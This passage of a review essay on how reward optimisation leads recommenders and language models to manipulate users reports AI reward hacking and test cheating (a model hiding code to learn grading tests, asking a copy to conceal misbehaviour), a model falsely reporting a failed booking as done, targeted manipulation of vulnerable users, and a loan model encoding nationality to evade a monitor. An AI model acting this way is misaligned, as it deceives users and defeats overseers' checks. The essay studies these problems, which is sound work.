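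Standard learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which tunes settings such as the learning rate by training many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and slightly varies the settings. The method ranked learners by the same measure as before, their error or reward on the last step of the interval. Each agent in the game still had a discount factor of 0.

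With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed. An engineer who added population-based training just to find a better learning rate would have ended up with agents that behaved in the opposite way, even though the performance metric had not changed.

The selection step explains much of this. A learner that has been cooperating scores higher on the last step than one that has been defecting, so selection copies it, even though its own updates never accounted for the later benefit. Selection therefore works over a longer period than the learner does when the interval is several steps long. Krueger and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the selection step with an outer learning algorithm that maximised total reward over the interval, which also produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

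Population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, so there must be another mechanism. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favors cooperators because of a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its present reward tends to be higher. If one agent in a cooperating group starts to defect, it earns 0.5 once and gets copied. On the next step it earns −0.5, drops to the bottom of the ranking, and is replaced by a copy of another agent.

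Plain Q-learning can be misled by the same correlation, even without a population. It keeps an average reward for each action, and an agent that mostly repeats its last action will mostly record 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting. In 3 of 5 runs, an agent with a discount factor of 0 kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Of 30 runs that included those five, 10 failed.

In the Q-learning runs, however, Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and started the game as if it had just cooperated. Without some preparation of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. The runs show that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but they don't show that such failures are common.

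### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender predicts what that user will click on and puts one article at the top. Users become more loyal to the site if the top article suits them. Seeing an article on a topic also raises their interest in that topic, an effect based on psychological research in which repetition made claims seem truer.

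The experiment compared 20 recommenders with and without population-based training over 20 trials, using accuracy as the measure of performance. Accuracy improved faster with population-based training, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience was typically a single type of user.

More accurate recommenders might change their users more for ordinary reasons, so recommenders have to be compared at equal accuracy. Those with population-based training caused less change than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it. Apparently only fairly strong learners picked up the incentive, which agrees with the idea that an incentive can be revealed but not pursued until the learner is good enough. The 60% threshold is specific to this simulation and isn't evidence about real sites.

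The simulation's rules made every recommendation affect the users, so some change was guaranteed. The experiment tested whether a different training method would make that change larger. The result also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of users and on the audience changing faster than individual interests. It might not carry over if real users' interests change faster than users join or leave a site.

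Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping, which trains several learners in parallel and moves each one to a different copy of the environment after every step. If two recommenders swapped users, the one that showed provocative content would lose 0.1 in reward, and the other would collect the extra 0.3 from the user whose interests had narrowed. Changing the user would then give a learner no advantage over its rivals.

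In the two small tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary algorithms. The main exception was a population of only 10 learners with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In every run, context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

Swapping didn't work in the news simulation. With population-based training, users changed about as fast and as much as before. Without that training, swapping mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because its copies become different over time. Once one copy has mostly sports fans and another mostly politics readers, a learner that moves between them faces a different task each time. Groups of real users differ from the start, so a company would probably run into this problem sooner.

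### Polarising users to earn later clicks

The news simulation used population-based training and a small network that predicted clicks. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) asked whether standard reinforcement learning would do something similar. They define user tampering as a recommender manipulating a user's opinions through its suggestions as part of a policy to increase long-term engagement.

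Their definition distinguishes learnable user tampering from exploited user tampering, much like the distinction between revealed and pursued incentives. Tampering is learnable if the agent can influence the user's hidden opinions and doing so would raise its expected reward. The agent exploits it if its policy differs, in at least one situation, from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions. Without that effect, the two-state recommender would show balanced content at every discount factor, because provocative content would bring no later gain. Its choice of provocative content at a discount factor of 0.9 is therefore exploitation.

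Tampering with users also differs from tampering with a reward function. The agent changes the people who click, who are part of its environment, but leaves the program that counts their clicks intact.

In the simulation, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each click earns a reward of 1. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing content and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. The other four users are moderate left, centrist, moderate right and strong right.

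Content from the opposing side makes left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on content from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this effect from a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. The agent receives only the number of recommendations and clicks for each source, so it has no direct information about users' opinions.

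Such a strategy can produce many more clicks. Suppose each right-wing item raises the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing content by a fifth. Showing thirty left-wing items without polarising the user would get 12 clicks on average. Showing four right-wing items first would get only 0.4 clicks from those items, but would raise the chance to its limit. The remaining 26 left-wing items would then get 19.5 clicks, for a total of 19.9.

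Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the agent with Q-learning and a discount factor of 0.999, then tested it for 10,000 episodes with each user. It learned the same strategy for all left-wing and right-wing users. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode finding out what the user clicked on. In the second quarter, it mainly recommended right-wing content, although this got few clicks. In the second half, it recommended left-wing content to a user who had become more likely to click on it.

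The agent recommended what the centrist user already liked; that user's opinions could not be changed in the simulation. It also used the three-phase strategy on simulated users that weren't in its training. Both results make it hard to explain the opposing content as random exploration or as a general preference for one side.

A simple baseline earned about as much reward as the agent. It recommended sources at random for the first ten steps and then stuck to the one with the highest click rate. Training led to the agent's strategy again and again even though it brought little or no extra reward, and Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this a reason for more concern. But about three of the baseline's ten random recommendations would have come from the opposing side, so it must also have polarised its users to some extent, without being designed to.

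The simulation is very small, as Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge, with three sources and one way to change opinions. They used Q-learning with a table of values because it reliably approaches the best policy, whereas companies mostly use neural networks, which may not find it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which policy earns the most reward in this environment, but weaker evidence about what a commercial system would learn.

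A different model of users can remove most of the incentive. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) is a master's thesis that builds on an earlier version of Kasirzadeh and Evans's work. It places users and content on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Content close to a user's belief pulls the belief toward it, while content far from the belief pushes it away. Dissatisfied users may leave. Sparr trained agents with a neural network and tested them on 1,000 users.

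An agent rewarded for any click shifted users' beliefs little on average. Users gathered around two moderate positions, which increased the distance between left and right but reduced the number of people with extreme views. The agent's click rate was 0.60, compared with 0.61 for a hand-written rule that identified each user's favourite content and kept recommending it. When Sparr rewarded an agent only for clicks on far-left and far-right content, the agent moved most users to the extremes and had a click rate of 0.59.

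The two simulations probably disagree because they reward changed users differently. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, polarised users click more, but in Sparr's, the chance of a click depends on the distance between the content and the user's belief, so a moderate shown moderate content clicks about as often as an extremist shown extreme content. In the two-state example, this would be like setting the narrowed user's reward at 0.5, which removes any reason to give up reward to change the user. The new reward gave Sparr's second agent a reason to change users.

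Whether real recommenders have this incentive therefore depends on facts about people that neither simulation measured. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) warns that modelling choices strongly affect such simulations' results, and that even large experiments on recommenders have reached opposite conclusions. Some evidence comes from real platforms. For example, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign had lasting effects through the recommender.

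### Making predictions come true

A reward for accurate prediction can create a similar incentive. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, describe a platform that first predicts what its users will do and then influences them to do it. They illustrate this predict-then-modify strategy with a fictitious company that wants to sell driver risk scores to an insurer:

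1. The company trains a model to predict how much each driver will use its app at the wheel in seven days' time.
2. It makes predictions for a sample of drivers and gives them to the insurer.
3. During the week, a reinforcement learning agent adjusts the number, type and delivery of notifications. Its reward is higher the closer each driver's behaviour comes to the prediction.
4. At the end of the week, the insurer compares the predictions with what happened and finds them impressively accurate.

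The insurer wanted to avoid risky drivers, but the demonstration has made some drivers riskier. They will have used their phones more while driving because the model predicted that they would.

Shmueli and Tafti analyse the effect with the usual breakdown of prediction error. Without any influence on users, the expected squared error for people with a given profile is

$$\sigma^2 + b^2 + v$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the natural variation between those people, $b$ is their true average minus the model's average prediction, and $v$ is the variation that comes from training the model on limited data. If notifications change the average behaviour by $m$, the error becomes

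$$\tilde\sigma^2 + (m+b)^2 + v$$

where $\tilde\sigma^2$ is the variation between people after the change. Suppose drivers with a certain profile use the app for 20% of their time at the wheel and the model predicts 30%. Then $b$ is −10 percentage points. With $\sigma^2 = 25$ and $v = 4$, the expected error is $25+100+4$, or 129. If notifications raise usage by 10 points, the error falls to 29. The model is as wrong about undisturbed drivers as before, but it now appears much better.

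If the variation stays the same, any increase of less than 20 points reduces the error in this example. If the model is right on average, the company has no reason to cause such an increase, but it could still gain by making drivers behave more alike, which lowers $\tilde\sigma^2$. If this brought the variation down to 9, the error would be 13. Influence can't reduce $v$, and an unreliable model may push people in erratic directions.

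The insurer would struggle to notice this. An ordinary A/B test, which randomly divides people into two groups and treats them differently, would spread the influenced drivers over both groups, so their effect would cancel out in the comparison. The insurer might find out only later, when the scores were less accurate for drivers it hadn't influenced.

This analysis is theoretical, and Shmueli and Tafti say they offer no new evidence of platforms doing it. They point out that platforms have the means, since Facebook has used reinforcement learning to influence whether people click on push notifications. But a company would have to reward its agent for agreement with predictions it had already made, which is an odd thing to do by accident, though they think it could happen through malice, short-sightedness or error. A recommender rewarded for clicks could polarise its users without anyone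 choosing such an unusual reward.

### Users who game the system, and changes they would welcome

The people in a system also act strategically. A driver might put the phone away for a week to get a better insurance score. Shmueli and Tafti note that such a user manipulates the input data to get a favourable prediction, whereas in their scenario the platform changes people's behaviour to match a prediction it has already made. An attacker who corrupts the training data changes the model's predictions and needn't change anybody's behaviour.

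Users can also adjust their behaviour to resist influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a platform that keeps showing articles in favour of a proposal (+1) to a user who opposes it (an opinion of −1). If the user always clicks, their opinion ends up at a weighted average of the two positions, such as −0.2 if the original opinion has a weight of 0.6. If they click less and less, their opinion returns to −1 in the long run. They can also adapt their clicking to keep the change below a chosen limit. To the platform, such a user may look like someone who has lost interest, so a fall in clicks doesn't necessarily mean that tastes have changed.

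Many changes in people's preferences are welcome. Suppose a music service occasionally plays jazz to a listener who knows only pop. She skips most of it at first, but eventually comes to love jazz and listens more than ever. The numbers could be exactly those of the two-state recommender, with a reward of 0.4 at first, a 10% chance of a lasting change, and a reward of 0.8 afterwards. A reward that counts only clicks would be the same for her as for a user whose interests have narrowed.

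*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues against a blanket ban on recommenders changing users' preferences, because users often consent to such changes. Meta-preferences are preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to enjoy a wider range of music. Krueger and colleagues make a related distinction between removing an agent's incentive to change people and rewarding it for keeping them as they are. The second approach would give the agent a reason to withhold a good argument from someone it might persuade.

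One possible standard is how people would have changed without the recommender, which *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) suggests a designer could treat as safe. This standard would help identify the narrowed user, but the jazz listener would also fall outside it if she would never have come across jazz on her own.

Asking users doesn't fully settle the matter either, because their answers may depend on when they are asked. The listener might have refused the jazz beforehand and be grateful for it now, and a user whose interests have narrowed might also be content with the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the MDP so that a person's reward function can change and the agent's actions can influence it. It compares eight possible goals for such an agent and finds that each may either fail to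 avoid undesirable influence or make the agent too cautious to be practical.

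## Whether better learning would remove the problem

A recommender that learned from little data, trained reliably and kept working as its audience changed would earn more clicks. It might still earn them by narrowing its users' interests. The argument that better learning wouldn't solve this has three premises:

1. The three obstacles are failures to find or keep a policy that scores well on the given reward.
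2. Sometimes the best-scoring policy changes people, or the measurement, in ways nobody wanted.
3. Removing the obstacles brings learned policies closer to the best-scoring one.

If all three are true, removing the obstacles alone doesn't remove the unwanted behaviour, and it may bring the behaviour out.

The first premise follows mostly from how researchers define the obstacles. For instance, Azar and colleagues count the samples an agent needs to get within a stated distance of the best achievable value. Value here means expected total reward, so the definition excludes anything the reward leaves out.

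Gilbert and colleagues state a version of the second premise, arguing that the risks of reinforcement learning come from how designers specify the task, so a system that demonstrably reaches its goal can still shape people's behaviour without their consent. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further, claiming that training on reward inherently creates an incentive to influence the source of the reward by any means possible. That seems too strong for an office heating agent, which has little influence over anyone, but the argument works even if the premise holds only sometimes.

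In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that more capable agents often scored higher on a flawed reward and lower on the true one, which supports the third premise. Williams and colleagues likewise expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective.

The two-state recommender shows how better learning could produce the behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.9, always showing balanced content is worth 5.0 and the best policy is worth 5.9. A learner that gets within 1 point of the best may settle on always showing balanced content, but one that reliably gets within 0.5 has to show provocative content at least some of the time.

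### Experiments on social media feeds

Social media is an obvious place to check whether high-scoring systems change people. Researchers can randomly give some users a chronological feed, which lists recent posts from accounts they follow, and compare them with users whose feed comes from an algorithm that predicts what they will engage with.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes such an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Users who switched to a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. But over three months, their views on political issues and feelings about the other party's supporters did not change significantly. The natural reading of this result is the headline of an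 Axios report, *New research suggests Facebook algorithm doesn't drive polarization* (2023).

An experiment on X makes that interpretation less certain. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to the chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. There were about 5,000 participants, according to the University of St. Gallen, where Hodler works. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more active and moved towards conservative positions, particularly on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the opposing side.

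The difference between the two directions may explain why the earlier experiment found no effect. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that initial exposure to the algorithm has lasting effects on people's attitudes and which accounts they follow. Someone who followed a political commentator because the algorithm recommended him will still see his posts in a chronological feed. The Facebook and Instagram experiment turned the algorithm off for people who already had it, so it could have missed an effect that had occurred years earlier.

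The X experiment is good evidence that a feed which raises engagement can also change political opinions. But it doesn't show that the change in opinions helped to raise engagement. People may have been more active because the posts interested them, and changed their views as a side effect. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare an algorithm trained on later engagement with one that ignores it, and see which changes its users' opinions more.

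The gain in engagement may not be reliable either. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates moving every user to a chronological feed. The change reduced retweets by an average of 1.5 per user, but engagement rose in a third of the runs.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied whether people want what such an algorithm selects. In February 2023 they collected the top ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

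The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the algorithm's average pick would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological tweets. The algorithm's picks were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (both by 0.24 standard deviations), and political tweets made readers feel somewhat worse about their opponents. Users didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked, although earlier experiments at Twitter found that its ranking increased the time people spent on the platform.

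Time spent is therefore a poor proxy for what these users said they wanted. However, the ratings record immediate reactions to at most 20 tweets, not lasting changes in the person. Milli and colleagues also warn against blaming algorithms too quickly. Gilbert and colleagues mention criticism that YouTube radicalises people, but Milli and colleagues cite later research in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

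### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, three days after completing its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In its early assessment, this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

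None of the three obstacles seems to have been responsible. The model scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

This is strong evidence that a model can do better on its developer's measurements while behaving worse by the developer's own standards. It's weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up ratings alone, because the update combined several changes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback. Because flattery earned approval immediately, this case is simpler than that of a recommender that gives up clicks today to get more later. OpenAI doesn't report whether the update changed users in any lasting way.

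### Capable agents with flawed rewards

Outside a simulation, nobody can measure exactly how good a system's behaviour is. Pan and colleagues therefore used four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, managing a diabetic patient's insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For these tasks they wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and the true reward each was meant to represent. They trained agents with small and large networks on the proxies, then scored them on the true rewards.

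In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a busy road. The true aim was to keep journeys short, but the proxy rewarded average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop at the entrance and never merge.

Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and one more is waiting to merge. If it merges and everyone slows to 27, the average speed is 27. If it stays stopped, 20 cars travel at 30 and one at 0, for an average of 28.6. Staying stopped therefore scores better on the proxy, even though the people in that car never reach their destination.

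Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in true reward. In four of those five, the drop came suddenly once the network reached a certain size, so it was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. The other four proxies caused no drop. One of them rewarded the Riverraid agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the true score, although a few agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start.

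Pan and colleagues came closest to testing the first obstacle when they varied the length of training rather than the size of the network. An agent that needs less experience gets further in the same number of steps, so longer training resembles more efficient learning. Using a Riverraid proxy reward that put too little weight on smooth flying, they found that training at first improved both the proxy and true rewards but later lowered the true one.

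The evidence from language models is more complicated. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges so that they would have a true reward to compare with. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels as proxies for the true reward.

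As training continued, the true reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe its course under reinforcement learning as

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the true reward peaks at about 1.8 when $d$ is 4.5 and falls back to near zero when $d$ reaches 12. A developer with this reward model should stop at 4.5, even though the proxy reward is still rising.

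Model size mattered less in Gao and colleagues' experiments than Pan and colleagues' results might suggest. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both reached their peak after moving about the same distance, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same. The two studies' results may differ because Gao and colleagues' policies both began as competent language models, whereas Pan and colleagues' small networks may have been unable to represent the harmful policy. Together, the studies support the third premise more strongly for the amount of optimisation than for model size.

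A reward can be mostly right and still favour the wrong answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes a flawed reward as

$$r=\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s$$

where $q$ is the true probability that an answer is acceptable, $s$ is a feature that the preference data happen to reward, and $\alpha$ is now the share of the reward that tracks the truth. In an invented case, $\alpha$ is 0.7 and $s$ is flattery. A frank answer with $q=0.9$ and $s=0.2$ earns 0.69, while a flattering one with $q=0.6$ and $s=1$ earns 0.72. A learner that can't yet tell 0.69 from 0.72 will choose the frank answer about half the time. A better learner will choose the flattering one every time.

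### Training on users' approval

Williams and colleagues trained language models directly on feedback from users simulated by other models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and mostly behaved well. Over several rounds, they trained it to produce more conversations like those that earned a thumbs-up and fewer like those that earned a thumbs-down.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had gone through. In another, users asked for support in acting on harmful wishes, such as taking drugs again, and the model learned to encourage them to do so.

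At first every simulated user rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic. The researchers then limited this to 2% of the users in the therapy conversations, whose descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Encouraging everybody would have lost the model approval from the other 98%, so the model could earn the highest reward only by telling the two groups apart. It learned to do so and gave appropriate answers to nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't distinguish this model from the original.

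In exploratory runs, Williams and colleagues also trained on rewards from conversations of up to ten steps. Other researchers had suggested that training over long horizons would produce the most manipulation, but these runs were so unstable that harmful behaviour didn't increase much compared with conversations of one or two steps.

This is the most direct support for the claim that better learning may bring out the behaviour, since one of the three obstacles was apparently limiting the harm. But it's only a hint, because nobody stabilised the training and repeated the test, and real users may not reward the answers that simulated users did. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which real people were misled in similar but less serious ways.

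### Whether newer models exploit their rewards less

A test from June 2026 gives little support for the idea that more capable models will stop behaving this way because they better understand what people want. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

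The model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
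| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. But the result covers one model on one set of tasks, and METR believes the wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat. The test also doesn't show how the model learned to cheat, since METR evaluated only the finished model.

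Better test results from a later model wouldn't settle the question either. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents. If a future model shows much less bad behaviour, METR will worry that it has learned to avoid detection, and a test before release can't rule that out.

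### Spending the savings on a better reward

An efficient learner could use a reward that is slow or expensive to collect but closer to what the designer wants. Suppose a recommendation system's reward came from a careful interview with the user a month after each recommendation, at 20 euros per interview. Training would cost 20 million euros if the agent needed a million interviews, which nobody would pay, but 20,000 euros if it needed a thousand. At that price, the owner could use interviews instead of clicks as the reward.

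The mathematics is quite kind to this objection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the improvement in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. If $K$ isn't the limit, 10,000 comparisons already allow about 80% of the improvement that a million would. A modest number of careful judgements could therefore be worth more than a huge number of hasty ones. There is a minimum, though, because Gao and colleagues found that reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

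The same formula implies that the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, and a policy that moves further risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues also cite a proof by Joar Skalse and colleagues that, except in trivial cases, a proxy reward is safe from hacking only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. A better proxy reduces the problem but will rarely meet that condition.

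Asking people what they want also has drawbacks. Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets users said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but it may also have reinforced opinions users already held. And if the reward is a user's satisfaction after a year, the agent can earn it by making changes that take a year, including changes to what satisfies the user.

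This objection is right that more efficient learning makes better rewards practical, and for some systems that may be its most valuable effect. But the improvement would come from changing the reward. A company that used the added efficiency to maximise clicks faster would see no such improvement.

### Generalising to the intended goal

Some also hope that agents which cope well with new situations will do what their designers intended in those situations. Under the first premise, brittleness is a failure to score well, and cases of goal misgeneralisation are evidence that this failure can involve pursuing the wrong goal. The CoinRun agents ran past the coin even though the reward formula was correct. An agent that generalised better might have gone for the coin, which would have improved its behaviour as well as its score.

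So better learning would remove the problem where the reward is right and the training data are ambiguous, but not where the reward itself favours the unwanted behaviour. If the two-state recommender generalised better, it would recognise more kinds of users whose interests it can narrow.

Williams and colleagues' results suggest that good intentions learned earlier may not survive later training. Their model had already learned to refuse harmful requests, but a few rounds of training on users' approval undid much of this. The new behaviour consistently spread to other topics within the same setting, and often to different settings. Continuing safety training alongside the user feedback restored little of the old behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as three-quarters of the total.

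### Policies that don't aim at reward

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action, but doesn't necessarily make the trained policy want more reward. Similarly, a dog trained with biscuits may sit without thinking about biscuits. If he's right, we can't tell which policy training will produce just by knowing which one scores best.

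This warning about the third premise is sound. An agent that never tries provocative content can't learn how much reward it would bring. Krueger and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing between revealed and pursued incentives.

A policy that doesn't care about reward can still learn unwanted behaviour if the behaviour occurs now and then and training strengthens it. When Williams and colleagues let their models reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering, the models almost always justified harmful advice by claiming that it was good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but it fits Turner's account well.

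Turner's point also suggests a risk in efficient exploration. Some policies are safe at present only because the agent hasn't found anything that brings more reward. Methods that reduce sample complexity by seeking out untried actions make that safety less likely to last.

### The same problem without reinforcement learning

There is evidence that the trouble also arises in systems that don't use reinforcement learning, so it may be a mistake to treat it as a problem with the method. Krueger and colleagues' prediction test involved no reward, and Gilbert and colleagues noted in 2022 that the large social media sites mostly used static models retrained on users' histories.

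*Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (Burghardt and Lerman, 2021) simulated such a recommender with 4,000 users and 200 items. The recommender predicted each user's choices from those of similar users, recommended the likeliest item and retrained on the result. The same item could become very popular in one run and unpopular in another. Recommending random items some of the time made the outcomes more stable and the predictions more accurate. Because the simulated users' tastes never changed, the study shows how recommendations can distort the data but not how they can change people.

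Over-optimisation also occurs without reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found it when they generated many answers and picked the one that the reward model scored highest, without training the policy further. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, and the formula for reinforcement learning also fits those results.

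The objection therefore extends the problem beyond reinforcement learning. Anyone who optimises hard for a measurable stand-in for their real goal can run into it, so replacing reinforcement learning with another method does not solve it. Reinforcement learning adds an explicit way to count later rewards, so an agent can accept fewer clicks now to change a user in ways that lead them to click more later.

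A company can introduce a longer horizon through the way it chooses between algorithms. Gilbert and colleagues describe the way companies deploy and revise their algorithms as a kind of human-driven reinforcement learning. If a company tests two static recommenders for three months and keeps the one with more engagement at the end, it selects for anything that raised engagement over those months, including changes in the users. This is true even if each recommender only predicts the next click.

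## Changing what the reward pays for

A company can stop a recommender from giving up clicks today for more clicks later by not rewarding later clicks. In the two-state example, a discount factor of 0 makes balanced content the best choice without making the agent less skilled. Several other remedies also change the objective rather than the agent's skill, but they try to keep more of the benefits of planning.

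### Ignoring later rewards

A one-step horizon is easy to implement, but it rules out good plans, such as preheating an office, along with bad ones. Selection between learners can also bring back the longer horizon, as it did in population-based training.

A short horizon can cause harm that a longer one would prevent. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, gives clickbait as an example. A misleading headline gets more engagement today, but users become disillusioned and engage less later. A recommender that looks one step ahead always picks the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. According to the paper, this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

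The paper also proves that long horizons can create an incentive to influence the user. In a deterministic setting, suppose the user has two possible sets of preferences and some action permanently switches them from the first to the second. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the switch than it ever could before, influencing the user becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. The same pattern holds for the two-state recommender, although its switch is random. A narrowed user yields more reward per step than a varied one, so however slowly provocative content works, some discount factor below 1 makes it worth showing. Changing the horizon therefore removes some incentives to influence people and creates others.

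### An overseer's judgement of the future

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some foresight while training on one step at a time. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step the agent receives

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training increases this sum for the current step and ignores all later rewards.

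In the cold office at 6 a.m., heating gives a reward of −3 and waiting gives 0, so an agent with a one-step horizon waits. If the overseer knows that staff arrive at eight and adds 4 to the reward for heating to show approval, the total is 1 and the agent preheats. A music service's overseer could likewise approve of playing some jazz to a pop listener. But the agent gets no approval for a plan whose benefit the overseer can't see.

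Farquhar and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, using the same rewards for both methods. The difference was that only ordinary reinforcement learning used rewards from later steps to train earlier ones.

In the first task, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests and for code that passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. This held over ten random seeds. The task is rather artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

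In the second task, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. In the made-up data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time, so discrimination earned more reward. The conventionally trained model never mentioned nationality but conveyed it through tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that she had very little disposable income. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

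The experiment shows that a model can learn to pass itself a hidden message, but it's weak evidence that monitoring caused this. The monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the researchers once reversed its reward by accident, and the conventionally trained model still hid the information. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

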